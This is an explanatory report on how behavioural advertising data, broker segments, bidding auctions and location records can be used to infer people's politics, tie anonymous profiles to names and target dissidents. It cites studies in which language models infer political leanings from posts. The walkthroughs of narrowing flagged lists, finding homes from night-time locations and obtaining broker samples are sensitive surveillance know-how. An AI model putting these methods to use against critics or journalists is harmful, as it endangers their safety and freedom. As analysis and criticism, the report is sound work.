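# How behavioural advertising data and profiling can be used to find and silence dissidents

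## What is behavioural targeting, and why does it matter to people who oppose a government?

Behavioural targeting means choosing what a person sees, usually an advertisement, based on records of what that person has done, such as pages read, apps opened, places visited and things bought. Companies keep these records as profiles, each a set of recorded and inferred facts attached to one person, account or device. Profiles let a seller of running shoes pay to reach mainly runners. Political interests show up in these records just as an interest in running does, so a government can learn a good deal about who opposes it from advertising data and use advertising tools to reach those people.

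In July 2018 the Danish state broadcaster DR revealed that Facebook's advertising system had an interest category called "treason". Experts told DR that an estimated 65,000 users carried the label, and that intelligence services in authoritarian states could use it to find people they considered subversive. The Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Facebook to stop telling advertisers which users are interested in treason*, gives the figure but not the users' nationality. In The Express Tribune's copy of the report, the experts named the Russian authorities as the ones who might search for these users, and Gizmodo identified the users as Russian in *Facebook's Ad Tools Labeled Thousands of Users as 'Interested' in Treason*. Facebook had removed the category the week before. A spokesman said the company had included it for "its historical significance" and dropped it because treason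 is illegal.

Software assigns such labels automatically, and nobody at Facebook had set out to list disloyal Russians. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Facebook gives each user a set of interests based on the user's activity. One account shown in the paper had the interest "Democracy", at first because its owner had clicked a related advertisement and later because the owner had liked a related page. Advertisers choose from the same interests, add a country or an age range, and get back the number of active users who match, but not their names.

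Being labelled as interested in treason does not mean that a person has committed it. Someone following a spy trial in the news could plausibly get the label, and Gizmodo recalled a journalist whom Facebook had marked as interested in Hezbollah. But an investigator might act on a label without asking why it was assigned. Finding the people with that label would have taken only one more step, because an advertiser could target that interest alone and track who clicked through. Cuevas and colleagues roughly estimated that extracting identifying details in this way from users with a sensitive label would cost between €0.015 and €1.50 per person, depending on how many were deceived. Neither Reuters nor Gizmodo reported that any security service had tried it.

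"Treason" was one of many sensitive interests that Facebook assigned to users. Cuevas and colleagues studied 2,092 interests that a panel had judged likely to reveal politics, religion, health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. In February 2019, 67% of Facebook users across 197 countries had been assigned at least one of the 1,000 most common of these interests. Facebook had assigned the interest "Homosexuality" to about 540,000 people in Saudi Arabia and 620,000 in Nigeria, both countries where being gay could bring the death penalty. By then, the company had withdrawn 25 of the 2,092 interests, including "Communism", "Socialism" and "Islam".

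### One phone, one advertisement

Facebook builds its labels largely from activity on its own service. Much of the rest of online advertising runs through an open market in which hundreds of companies exchange data about the same phone.

The developer of a free weather app has probably built in one or more software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies that adds functions, counts users, displays advertisements or earns money from data. An SDK can potentially read whatever the app can read. According to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, that may include the phone's location, nearby Wi-Fi access points and Bluetooth devices, and the sensor that registers how the owner is holding the phone. One company claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through an SDK in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps.

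Each record includes the phone's advertising ID, a code that the phone gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device. Until the owner resets it, a company can use it to combine activity from different apps, such as checking the weather in the morning and prayer times in the evening, into one profile. The US Federal Trade Commission rejects the industry's long-standing claim that these codes are anonymous, because many businesses routinely link them to names and addresses.

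The weather app now sells its empty ad space through real-time bidding, a split-second auction. A message called a bid request goes out to possible buyers, describing the phone and the person holding it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, listed the usual contents in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). Version 2.6 of OpenRTB, the main industry standard for these messages, adds detail about the app, according to the definitions in a code library on pkg.go.dev. A request need not contain all of the following.

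| What the fields describe | What a bid request can carry |
|---|---|
| The person | Advertising ID, cookie IDs and user IDs; audience segments; demographic data |
| The device | Brand, model, operating system, browser, language, IP address |
| Place and time | Country, region, city, postcode, coordinates, time zone |
| The app or page | Name, app-store ID, subject categories, keywords |
| The visit | Referring site, search queries, clicks, scrolling, mouse movement, session length |

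How much of this data bidders receive depends on the company running the auction. A sample request in Google's developer guide *リクエストを処理する* ("Processing the request") describes a Motorola razr 2024 in the Mexican state of Nuevo León. It includes a postcode, an IP address ending in zero and two user IDs, but the coordinates are blank and the location comes from the IP address. Google states in *Geographical Targeting* that it provides only a coarse location shared by a sufficiently large number of users. Other exchanges allow more detail in some respects. For example, Verve's *OpenRTB Specification* still supports fields for gender and year of birth that the OpenRTB standard has deprecated.

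Companies acting for advertisers receive the request and look the phone up in their own records, or in those of a firm that pools data from many sources. The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) gives a simplified example. A reader opens a news article about depression because a friend suffers from it. One bidder recognises the reader's IP address and advertising ID, and finds them in a segment called "Health & Fitness::Depression", a named group of profiles that an advertiser can buy or address. The bidder works for a maker of antidepressants and offers the highest price, so the maker's advertisement loads. Google says the whole exchange takes about 100 milliseconds.

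Losing bidders receive the request too. Arielle Garcia, who runs the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) for its 2026 report *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* that a company can therefore collect data from auctions it never wins. The ICO found that one visit to one website can expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations, and Citizen Lab estimates that the auctions broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with, gather records from the auctions and from SDKs, combine them and sell them.

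The auction standards in 2019 also had categories for politics, religion and ethnic groups. Companies told the ICO that these categories sometimes describe the page rather than the reader, so that advertisers can avoid unsuitable content. The ICO was not persuaded. Some of the industry's own documentation also listed audience targeting as a purpose. Once a page's subject is sent alongside an identifier, it becomes information about the reader, which is what matters to someone reading a banned opposition newspaper, whatever the category was meant for.

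### How specific segments get

Outsiders rarely see the full list of segments, but they did in 2023, after the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl found a spreadsheet on the public website of Xandr, an advertising marketplace that Microsoft had bought from AT&T. The May 2021 file contains 651,463 segments from 93 data suppliers, according to Dachwitz's *The adtech industry tracks most of what you do on the Internet*. Microsoft took the file down after journalists asked about it.

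Cars are the largest group, but the list also covers politics in some detail. The Markup found segments for supporters of immigration rights, gun control, organised labour and Black Lives Matter, and for people who had attended a political protest or would volunteer for one. Others covered voting history, donations to candidates and causes, and visits to mosques, churches and congressional offices. Segments based on personality were also for sale, including "Rebellious spirits" and people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life".

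The file lists journalists as a group that buyers could target. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), citing the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, names the segments "uk_femalejournalists" and "Journalists and News", and mentions a third for people interested in CPJ itself. Dachwitz found that buyers could also target lawmakers, politicians, soldiers and police.

The file contains descriptions of lists, not the lists themselves (Christl, 2023, *The Xandr File*), so nobody can tell from it how many people "uk_femalejournalists" contained or whether they were female journalists in the UK. Some entries are not groups of people. One with "neg_blm" in its name is a set of keywords for keeping advertisements away from coverage of Black Lives Matter. More than 50,000 segments carry the label "custom", which Xandr reserved for particular clients. About 40,000 segments mention EU countries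 and about 30,000 the United States, while China and African countries such as Nigeria come up far less. The file is therefore good evidence that the trade sorted people by politics and profession in rich democracies, but much weaker evidence about people living under authoritarian governments. A Chinese or Egyptian exile in Berlin, however, lives in a market that the file covers well.

### Records, guesses and reach

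"Advertising data" can mean three different things, and the danger to a critic of a government depends on which one someone holds.

Observed data records events, such as a phone being at certain coordinates at a certain time or an account liking a page. It can be wrong, and the industry itself admits that much of the location data on the market is inaccurate. Citizen Lab points out that this protects an individual less than one might expect, because an agency following one person does not care if 90% of a dataset is flawed, so long as that person's device is in it.

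An inferred trait is a guess from such records, for example that someone is probably religious, depressed or against the government. The Markup spoke to Paul Bowers, a supermarket customer whose file placed him in a segment called "Tough Times", meant for older people on low incomes in inner-city apartments. He and his wife were doing well, and he suspected that the guess was based on the neighbourhood of his local shop. An error like this costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent. It could do much more harm if the segment were a list of suspected protesters and the buyer were a police force.

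Reach is the ability to show something on one person's screen, or on the screens of everyone in a segment. It does not require seeing the data. Dachwitz notes that advertisers can normally target a segment without getting the list of device IDs inside it, so many companies in the trade say they are not data brokers. Some of them do sell raw data, however. Reach can also be very narrow. CPJ recounts that University of Washington researchers who knew a phone's advertising ID and its owner's usual apps could reliably send advertisements to that one phone.

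The 2018 label let advertisers reach people with an inferred trait without giving them any observed data. A broker's file of phone movements contains only observations, but someone can use it to infer people's opinions by checking which phones were at the demonstration.

### Dissidents and hostile actors

A dissident here means anyone a government treats as an opponent for what they say, believe or organise, whether or not they see themselves as one. This includes party activists, exiles, reporters who have published something embarrassing, and people who have only followed a page the government dislikes.

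A hostile actor is whoever uses the data against the person it describes. The actor may be a foreign state. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in *America's hidden security crisis* (2023) that Google and other firms send auction data about people in the United States to Russia and China, where national law lets security agencies obtain it. Google denies wrongdoing and told other outlets that its restrictions on such data are the strictest in the industry. The actor may also be the person's own government, as in Hungary, where domestic intelligence uses Webloc, a tool that tracks phones with advertising data, or a contractor that tracks people for a client. Private groups and individuals can be hostile actors too, since almost anyone can open an advertising account. Cuevas and colleagues warn of campaigns that send hate speech to people with a particular ethnic, religious or sexual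 label.

Between an ordinary advertising record and a silenced critic lie five steps.

- **Infer:** someone, or more often some software, works out from behaviour what a person probably believes.
- **Identify:** someone ties a profile that carries no name to a real person.
- **Obtain:** a hostile actor gets hold of the data, by buying it, demanding it or joining the auctions.
- **Reach:** the hostile actor uses the data to get to the person, on a screen or at an address.
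- **Suppress:** the person stops speaking or organising, or other people do after seeing what happened.

The steps can come in a different order. A security service that already has a journalist's name can skip the inference, buy location data and look for the phone that stays overnight at the journalist's address. Suppression can also happen without an arrest, through the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or activity because they fear surveillance. That fear can spread to people whose data no official has ever looked at.

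## How accurately can a person's politics be inferred from their behaviour?

Software can tell the supporters of two large parties apart fairly well from what they like or write online, even when most of it isn't about politics. It is much worse at picking a small group out of a whole population, which is what a government looking for dissidents usually has to do. Whether the software's errors protect anyone depends on what the government does with the list of people it identifies.

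### Why small clues add up

A person's politics tends to go with their tastes, their neighbourhood and their friends. People mix with others who think as they do, and friends pick up both habits and opinions from one another. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice between a pickup truck and an electric car, and between brewed tea and a latte, as examples of tastes that go with politics.

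One such clue is weak. Suppose someone is equally likely to support either of two parties, and liking a certain band is 1.2 times as common among supporters of the first. Learning that they like the band raises the chance that they support the first party from 50% to about 55%. Ten independent clues of the same strength would each multiply the odds by 1.2, raising them to about 6.2 to 1, or a chance of 86%. Real clues overlap, because a fan of one country singer probably likes others too, so ten of them would raise the chance by less, but an advertising profile can hold hundreds.

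### Facebook Likes and Facebook's labels

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested whether Facebook Likes can predict personal traits. They used data from 58,466 volunteers in the United States, who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes through an app called myPersonality. The researchers recorded which of 55,814 Likes each person had, then reduced each person's record to 100 numbers that captured which Likes tend to occur together. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, weighted these numbers and combined them into a probability that the person had a given trait. The researchers tested the model only on people whose data they had not used to set the weights.

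For Democrats and Republicans the result was 85%, which means that if someone picked one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model would rank the two the right way round 85% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Labelling one person with nobody to compare them to is harder. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a result of 85% would mean labelling about 77% of people correctly in a group split evenly between the parties.

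Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait were obviously related to it. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on popular but less telling Likes, such as Britney Spears. People who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats. Avoiding political pages would therefore not have been enough to hide someone's politics. However, the test of political views covered only the 9,752 volunteers who had stated theirs on their Facebook profiles.

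Facebook based its political labels on users' Likes and their visits to other websites that carried its tracking code. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019), the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 963 US users to look up their labels in autumn 2018. About half (51%) had a political label. Of those, 73% called it very or somewhat accurate, and 27% called it not very or not at all accurate. Moderates disagreed with their labels more often (36%) than conservatives (25%) or liberals (20%).

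Facebook had given 37% of all users a political label they accepted, 14% a label they rejected, and the rest no label. The 73% is also a high estimate of accuracy, because it includes people who found their label only "somewhat" accurate.

### What language models infer from ordinary posts

Kosinski and colleagues needed data on thousands of people with known views before they could predict anyone else's. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have already learned many of the same associations, so a user can simply ask one to predict a person's politics. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues reported how well this works on two sets of Americans.

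The first set was 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had named their party on their profiles, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. They wrote 22,265 arguments between 2007 and 2018, in debates that the site's users had sorted into 23 categories such as politics, religion and music.

The second set was about 2,000 users of Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Reddit users do not state a party, so the researchers sampled people whose comments were well received in the partisan forums r/Conservative or r/democrats. They then collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, left out any from those two forums, and combined each person's comments in each remaining forum into a single text. To check the forum-based labels, five of the researchers guessed the political side of 50 commenters from one comment by each. Their guesses matched the labels 85% of the time on average.

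The researchers gave each text to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and state its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined the answers for each user in three ways:

- **Majority vote:** the party named for most of the user's texts wins.
- **Confidence-weighted average:** every text counts, but a text with confidence 5 counts five times as much as one with confidence 1.
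- **Maximum confidence:** only the texts with the user's highest confidence score count, and the majority among those wins.

Suppose a model labels three of a user's five texts "Republican" with confidence 1 and the other two "Democratic" with confidence 5. A majority vote would classify the user as a Republican, while the other two methods would classify them as a Democrat. Maximum confidence gave the best results in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text.

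The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people a model calls Republican who really are Republicans, and recall is the share of all Republicans that the model finds. With precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so a model with 80% precision and 60% recall scores 0.69. Lee and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two parties. A perfect model scores 1. When the parties are equal in size, as they nearly were here, tossing a coin scores about 0.5, and a score of 0.8 means the model is right about roughly four people in five.

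| GPT-4o's F1 score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One user, non-political texts combined by maximum confidence | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| One user, political texts combined by maximum confidence | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Predicting a person's politics from a single non-political text was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Combining a user's texts improved accuracy much more on Reddit than on Debate.org, probably because there were more texts to choose from. The average Reddit user had 21 non-political texts, of which the maximum-confidence method used two or three, while the average Debate.org user had five.

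The researchers had GPT-4o sort the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and those it classed as non-political included r/MarchAgainstNazis and r/AskLibertarians. They then trained a separate classifier to detect political text, removed the text it flagged, and repeated the test on half of the users. The Reddit score fell to 0.722, which is a better estimate of how well politics can be inferred from everyday chat. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.745 on the same filtered text, and it is small enough that a security service could run it on its own machines without sending anything to an AI company.

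Some subjects revealed far more about a person's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred people's politics almost as well from arguments about religion (0.742) as from arguments about politics (0.750), followed by science and health at just under 0.7. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed least. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites. Subjects revealed more when their vocabulary was close to that of politics or when the same people discussed both.

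Individual words showed the same pattern. GPT-4o was most confident about texts containing words such as "abortion", "tax" and "climate", but "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" also ranked high, while "foods" and "car" ranked low. Democrats and Republicans used some of the most revealing terms, such as "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model must have relied on how people used words as well as which words they chose.

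Texts that GPT-4o marked with the lowest confidence scored around 0.5, and those it marked with the highest scored above 0.8. Someone who needs only a few likely names can therefore keep the confident answers and discard the rest.

### Newer models and other kinds of data

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and far more capable models have been released since. A better model may infer politics more accurately from the same posts, but its accuracy is still limited by how much information about a person's politics those posts contain.

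Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tried to infer people's traits from the advertisements Facebook had shown them. Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target political beliefs directly in 2022, but its software still selects which advertisements each person sees, and that selection may reflect the person's politics. A browser extension recorded 435,314 advertisements seen by 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed each person's party from five options and was right 41.6% of the time.

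Chen and colleagues call this dramatically better than their baselines, but one of those was right only 3% of the time because it always guessed the conservative Coalition, which 28 of the 891 volunteers supported. Always guessing Labor, a more sensible baseline, would have been right 37% of the time. Predictions based on two years of advertisements were less than five percentage points more accurate than that.

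The researchers also compared several models with six people on 100 single browsing sessions. GPT-5 guessed gender correctly 76% of the time, against 60% for GPT-4o. For party, GPT-5 scored 25%, GPT-4o 26% and the people 25% on average. A sample of 100 is too small to rank these party scores, but there is no sign that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at inferring party from a handful of advertisements.

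Conversations with chatbots may reveal more. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had Llama-3.3-70B guess the users' personal characteristics. They also had the Google search and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian volunteers, and knew which party each had preferred in the 2024 general election. Searches were best for guessing religion and income, while chat histories were especially good for guessing age, education and voting preference.

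### Labels for sale are often wrong

A government that buys ready-made segments gets much less reliable information. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked more than 90 segments from 19 data brokers against what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. The brokers got gender right 42.3% of the time on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. They were more accurate for people in households without children (51.4%) than with them (37.2%), and the researchers suspected this was because families share devices.

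Brokers were better at identifying interests. Of the people they had labelled as interested in sports, 87.4% were, and the figures for fitness and travel were 82.1% and 72.8%. But these interests are common. About 67% of Australians are interested in sports, 48% in fitness and 56% in travel, so the labels improved on a random choice by between 30% and 71%. The researchers tested no political segments. Inferring political interest may be more like inferring an interest in travel than inferring gender, since both interests show in what people read, but that is a guess.

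Dissidents are much rarer than sports fans, and a later audit found worse results for a rare group. For *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) bought five segments meant to contain people who make decisions about their employers' technology. A US advertising campaign aimed at those segments reached such people no more often than one aimed at random. Two of the brokers had supplied lists of named people, which required no inference, but details such as job or location were wrong for most of those people. Other companies introduced further errors when they matched the names to web browsers.

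Accuracy varies between people as well as between brokers. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests of 15 brokers and examines how far a person's socio-economic status affects the accuracy and coverage of their profile.

These audits are consistent with the results from Likes and Reddit posts, because brokers work with poorer data. A broker often sees fragments of several people's browsing on a shared laptop, while Kosinski and colleagues had complete lists of Likes from accounts with one known owner. The 2023 audit also found that a publisher's own information about its readers worked better than anything the brokers sold. A state that can force a social network to hand over its records would therefore probably guess people's politics more accurately than one that buys audience segments from brokers.

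### Finding a few people among a million

Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from groups in which the trait being inferred was common. Dissidents may be one person in a thousand, so a much larger share of the people flagged as dissidents would be flagged wrongly.

If 1,000 people in a population of one million are dissidents, a test that is right 90% of the time for both dissidents and non-dissidents would flag 900 of the dissidents. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 999,000 people, which is 99,900. Only 900 of the 100,800 people flagged, or about 0.9%, would be dissidents.

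| The test is right for | Dissidents flagged | Others flagged | Dissidents as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of each group | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 99% of each group | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% of each group | 999 | 999 | 50% |

In a group where half the people are dissidents, the 90% test would have an F1 score of 0.90, higher than any score for GPT-4o in the table. Among the million people, its F1 score for finding dissidents is 0.02, only because the base rate, the share of dissidents in the population, is lower. So a score of 0.8 for telling Democrats from Republicans does not apply to a search for a small opposition.

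A list that is 99% wrong is still useful to someone who can narrow it down. If a second test is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps 810 of the 900 dissidents and 9,990 of the 99,900 others, so dissidents are now 7.5% of the list. A third such test leaves 729 dissidents and 999 others, which raises the share to 42%, but the three tests together miss 271 of the original 1,000 dissidents. These gains depend on the errors being independent. Two models that use the same posts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little.

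Location data can provide a more independent check. Suppose the government looks up which of the 100,800 flagged phones were near a banned demonstration and finds 1,000, half belonging to dissidents and half to neighbours, journalists and passers-by. A police force could question all 1,000 people in a few weeks once it had identified the phones' owners.

The errors protect people only if whoever uses the list has a reason to care about accuracy. A prosecutor who must prove a case in an independent court has one, and so does a police chief with too few officers to interview 100,800 people. But it costs very little to send that many threatening text messages or to add the names to a list for extra airport checks. A government that wants to frighten people may not mind that most of those it targets have done nothing. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that such predictions, "even if incorrect",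 could threaten a person's freedom or life.

The base rate also doesn't protect someone the government already suspects, because the government doesn't have to search a million people to find them. A guess about that person's sympathies that is right four times in five may be enough to decide whether to investigate further.

### Two American parties and a hidden opposition

American party politics is an easy case because there are two large parties, many people say which one they support, and everyday things such as cars and pop stars have taken on a political meaning. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other languages and political systems. Their models also had to assign everyone to one of two parties and could not classify anyone as indifferent to politics. Under an authoritarian government, many people would be indifferent, and others would have good reason to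 pretend to be.

Research from such countries has also found traces of political behaviour, but mostly from people who speak openly. *Content and Network Dynamics Behind Egyptian Political Polarization on Twitter* (2014) describes a classifier that correctly labelled 92% of tweets against Egypt's 2013 military intervention and 82% of those in favour. These scores are high, but the tweets were about the intervention itself, and it is much harder to infer the views of someone who stays silent.

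*Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023) has the same limit. Its author searched VK, Russia's largest social network, for hashtags and insults typical of each side and collected 10,551 profiles of people in Russia, 7,284 for the war and 3,267 against. Everyone in the anti-war group had posted against the war from an account the state could look up. A model trained on these profiles would learn what outspoken opponents have in common. Opponents who keep quiet may differ from them in age, job or family circumstances, and perhaps in which groups they dare to join.

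The accounts people follow may reveal more about their politics than what they write. *Face mask perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) scored VK users from 0 (loyal to the government) to 1 (strongly oppositional) using only the bloggers and public pages they subscribed to. This method works for people who never post, but it assumes that people follow sources they agree with. That is not true of a loyal official who monitors the opposition, or of an opponent who follows only state media to be safe.

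Governments also distort the evidence their own analysts would use. According to *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), Chinese censors delete posts, and local governments hire as many as two million people to write fake ones. Both practices make the remaining text harder to classify. A model trained on it could classify paid posts as real support, and its training data would contain few examples of serious criticism.

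The models also add errors, which affect some groups more than others. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, the model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users as being from other countries, often the US or Britain, partly because it treated fluent English as a sign that someone was American. It also labelled half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age of any user over 45. A model that made similar errors when looking for dissidents might miss those who don't fit a stereotype and flag harmless people who do.

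None of these studies tested whether software can find people who hide their opposition. Researchers would need a list of secret opponents to check the results against, and they do not have one. Security services come closer, because they have arrest records, informants' reports and intercepted messages. They could use these to train a model on their own country's opposition instead of relying on one trained on American Democrats and Republicans. State-linked users have already had AI models label people's political leanings, but the accuracy of those labels is not publicly known.

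## How is an anonymous profile tied to a named person?

A record without a name can still identify someone if the rest of it fits only one person. Anyone who knows a few facts about that person from another source can pick out their record and re-identify them. Location records are particularly easy to re-identify, and some companies sell tables that link advertising IDs directly to names. Language models have also made it cheap to identify the owner of a pseudonymous account from their writing.

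### Four places and times

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record located a person only roughly, by the hour and the phone mast, but four of these points were enough to single out 95% of people. Thousands of phones may be near a given mast at eight on a Monday morning, but few of them are also near a particular second mast at one o'clock, and after two more points usually only one phone is left.

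Blurring the data protects people only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly with the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

Critics objected that more people would share the same points in a larger dataset. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the objection on three months of records from a million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. These shares fell slowly as the researchers added people, and they used a model to estimate that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people.

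That last figure is an extrapolation. Assuming that people move independently, the lowest value the researchers could derive for 60 million people was 22% with four points and 87% with five. But El Emam's method did badly on their data. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, when the true share was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

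Singling out a phone does not reveal its owner's name, and the four points must come from another source, such as location-tagged posts or someone who saw the person. Suppose the police know from photographs and an informer that an organiser attended four meetings. They could look for phones that were at all four and see where else those phones went. Four meetings of the same group are less revealing than the random points in these studies, because other members were there too, but the police might be just as interested in those members.

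### Home and work

Someone can also start with an unknown phone and work towards a name by looking at where the phone goes. Most phones spend the night at their owner's home and the working day at the owner's workplace. Kochava, a US data broker, told potential customers that it determined a device's home from where the device rested between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The third most visited place is often a kindergarten, school or shopping mall, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, and knowing it can help to tell two neighbours apart.

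Estimates of the share of people who can be singled out by where they live and work vary widely. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research in which someone who already had people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two most visited phone masts. An analysis of US census data, cited in *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, put the share at 5%. Both estimates use areas rather than exact addresses. App data can be much more precise, and Kochava claimed its data was often accurate to less than 10 metres.

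Location data that precise may be enough to identify a family in a detached house. In a block of a hundred flats, the night-time location leaves many candidates, and the person's workplace is needed to narrow them down. A government has an advantage over a journalist because it may be able to look up everyone registered at an address.

### Tables that link advertising IDs to names

Instead of working out who a profile belongs to, a buyer can pay a company to identify the person, a service the trade calls "identity resolution". For Vice's 2021 article *Inside the Industry That Unmasks People at Scale*, a reporter posed as a customer and asked the data broker BIGDBM what it could supply. Its chief executive replied that the company linked US advertising IDs to full names and postal addresses, and to phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses where it had them. Another company, FullContact,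 advertised profiles of more than 275 million American adults.

Such a table can be used to add names to data that another company sold without them. Vice had earlier obtained records from the location broker Predicio that showed the precise movements of people who used a Muslim prayer app. The records contained advertising IDs but no names, so a buyer who also had a table like BIGDBM's could have used the IDs to match the records to names.

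The FTC sued Kochava over its sale of sensitive personal information. According to the agency, one Kochava product linked a person's advertising ID to their name, home address, email address and phone number, and had a field for political party. The company's "Database Graph" supposedly covered more than 300 million people in the United States, with up to 300 facts about each.

The FTC argued that advertising IDs "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", even to people who reset them, because Kochava linked several IDs to the same person and could potentially recognise that person after a reset. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but many of them quote Kochava's own marketing.

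A company hashes an email address or phone number by running it through a formula that turns it into a string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies that use the same formula can still match their records. The FTC's staff wrote that companies should not claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous, according to MediaPost's *FTC Tells Businesses*.

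The tables have gaps and errors. Vice confirmed that BIGDBM offered the links but did not report checking them. Neumann and colleagues found in their audits that companies often made mistakes when matching named people to browsers. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask users before tracking them, and Vice reported that only 4% of US users had agreed. Apps can still collect location and other revealing data without an advertising ID, as the military contractor Mike Yeagley told CPJ.

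Some surveillance tools show location data and names together. The security news site Krebs on Security (2024) reported on Babel Street, a company whose platform combines phone tracking with people-search services. Atlas, a company that checks whether its users' personal information is for sale, hired a private investigator who used a free trial of the platform to find the home addresses and daily movements of several New Jersey police officers whose families had already received death threats.

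### What reporters found in free samples

Brokers give away samples of their data to attract subscribers, and European journalists have used the samples to test how anonymous the data is. For *Targeting the EU*, the German news site netzpolitik.org, the Belgian newspaper L'Echo and their partners analysed two samples containing about 278 million phone locations in Belgium. They found 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, 756 at the European Parliament and 543 at NATO's headquarters.

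The reporters used these samples to find the home addresses of five current or former EU employees, three of them in senior positions. They looked for places where a phone's locations clustered, then checked doorbell signs, telephone directories and the legal notices on websites. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed where they lived and worked. The reporters did not try to name the owner of every device, so these five cases don't show how often the method succeeds.

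The reporters also found people they knew in the data. Nicolas Baudoux of L'Echo told CPJ that he had traced a colleague's movements in a sample covering about a million devices over two weeks in 2025. The data showed where the colleague lived and had been on holiday, even though the colleague had taken steps to avoid tracking. Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org found himself in a similar sample after allowing a weather app to use his location. Another free sample showed the home of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin.

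Other people barely appeared in the data. Shubham Kaushik, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, gave the reporters her advertising ID, and they found only one location for it. A sample may therefore reveal where one person lives but almost nothing about another. Samples may also look larger than they are, because some brokers add fake advertising IDs to real locations. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that bought data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before it is useful.

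Combining datasets can identify some people whom a single dataset can't. *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking* describes a one-day sample from 2024 with 380 million locations and 47 million advertising IDs from 137 countries. One day of movements is too little to identify many people, and many of the locations were rough estimates based on IP addresses. But when the reporters matched the sample with others they held, they could name users of a weather app in Germany and a messaging app in Norway, who confirmed that the data was theirs.

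Getting this location data required no special status. Reporters from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ posed as a new data analytics firm and received two weeks of movements from 64,000 Irish phones. According to the FTC, Kochava approved some requests for its free sample within 24 hours, even when the applicant gave a personal email address, "self" as the company and "business" as the purpose. One day of that sample covered more than 61 million devices. FTC staff used the sample to follow a phone from a women's reproductive health clinic to a single-family house.

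### Matching people to what they write

Dissidents who leave their phones at home may still be identifiable from what they publish. For a long time, identifying the author of pseudonymous posts required a skilled investigator or data already organised in tables. Narayanan and Shmatikov, for example, matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, but ordinary posts aren't organised that way.

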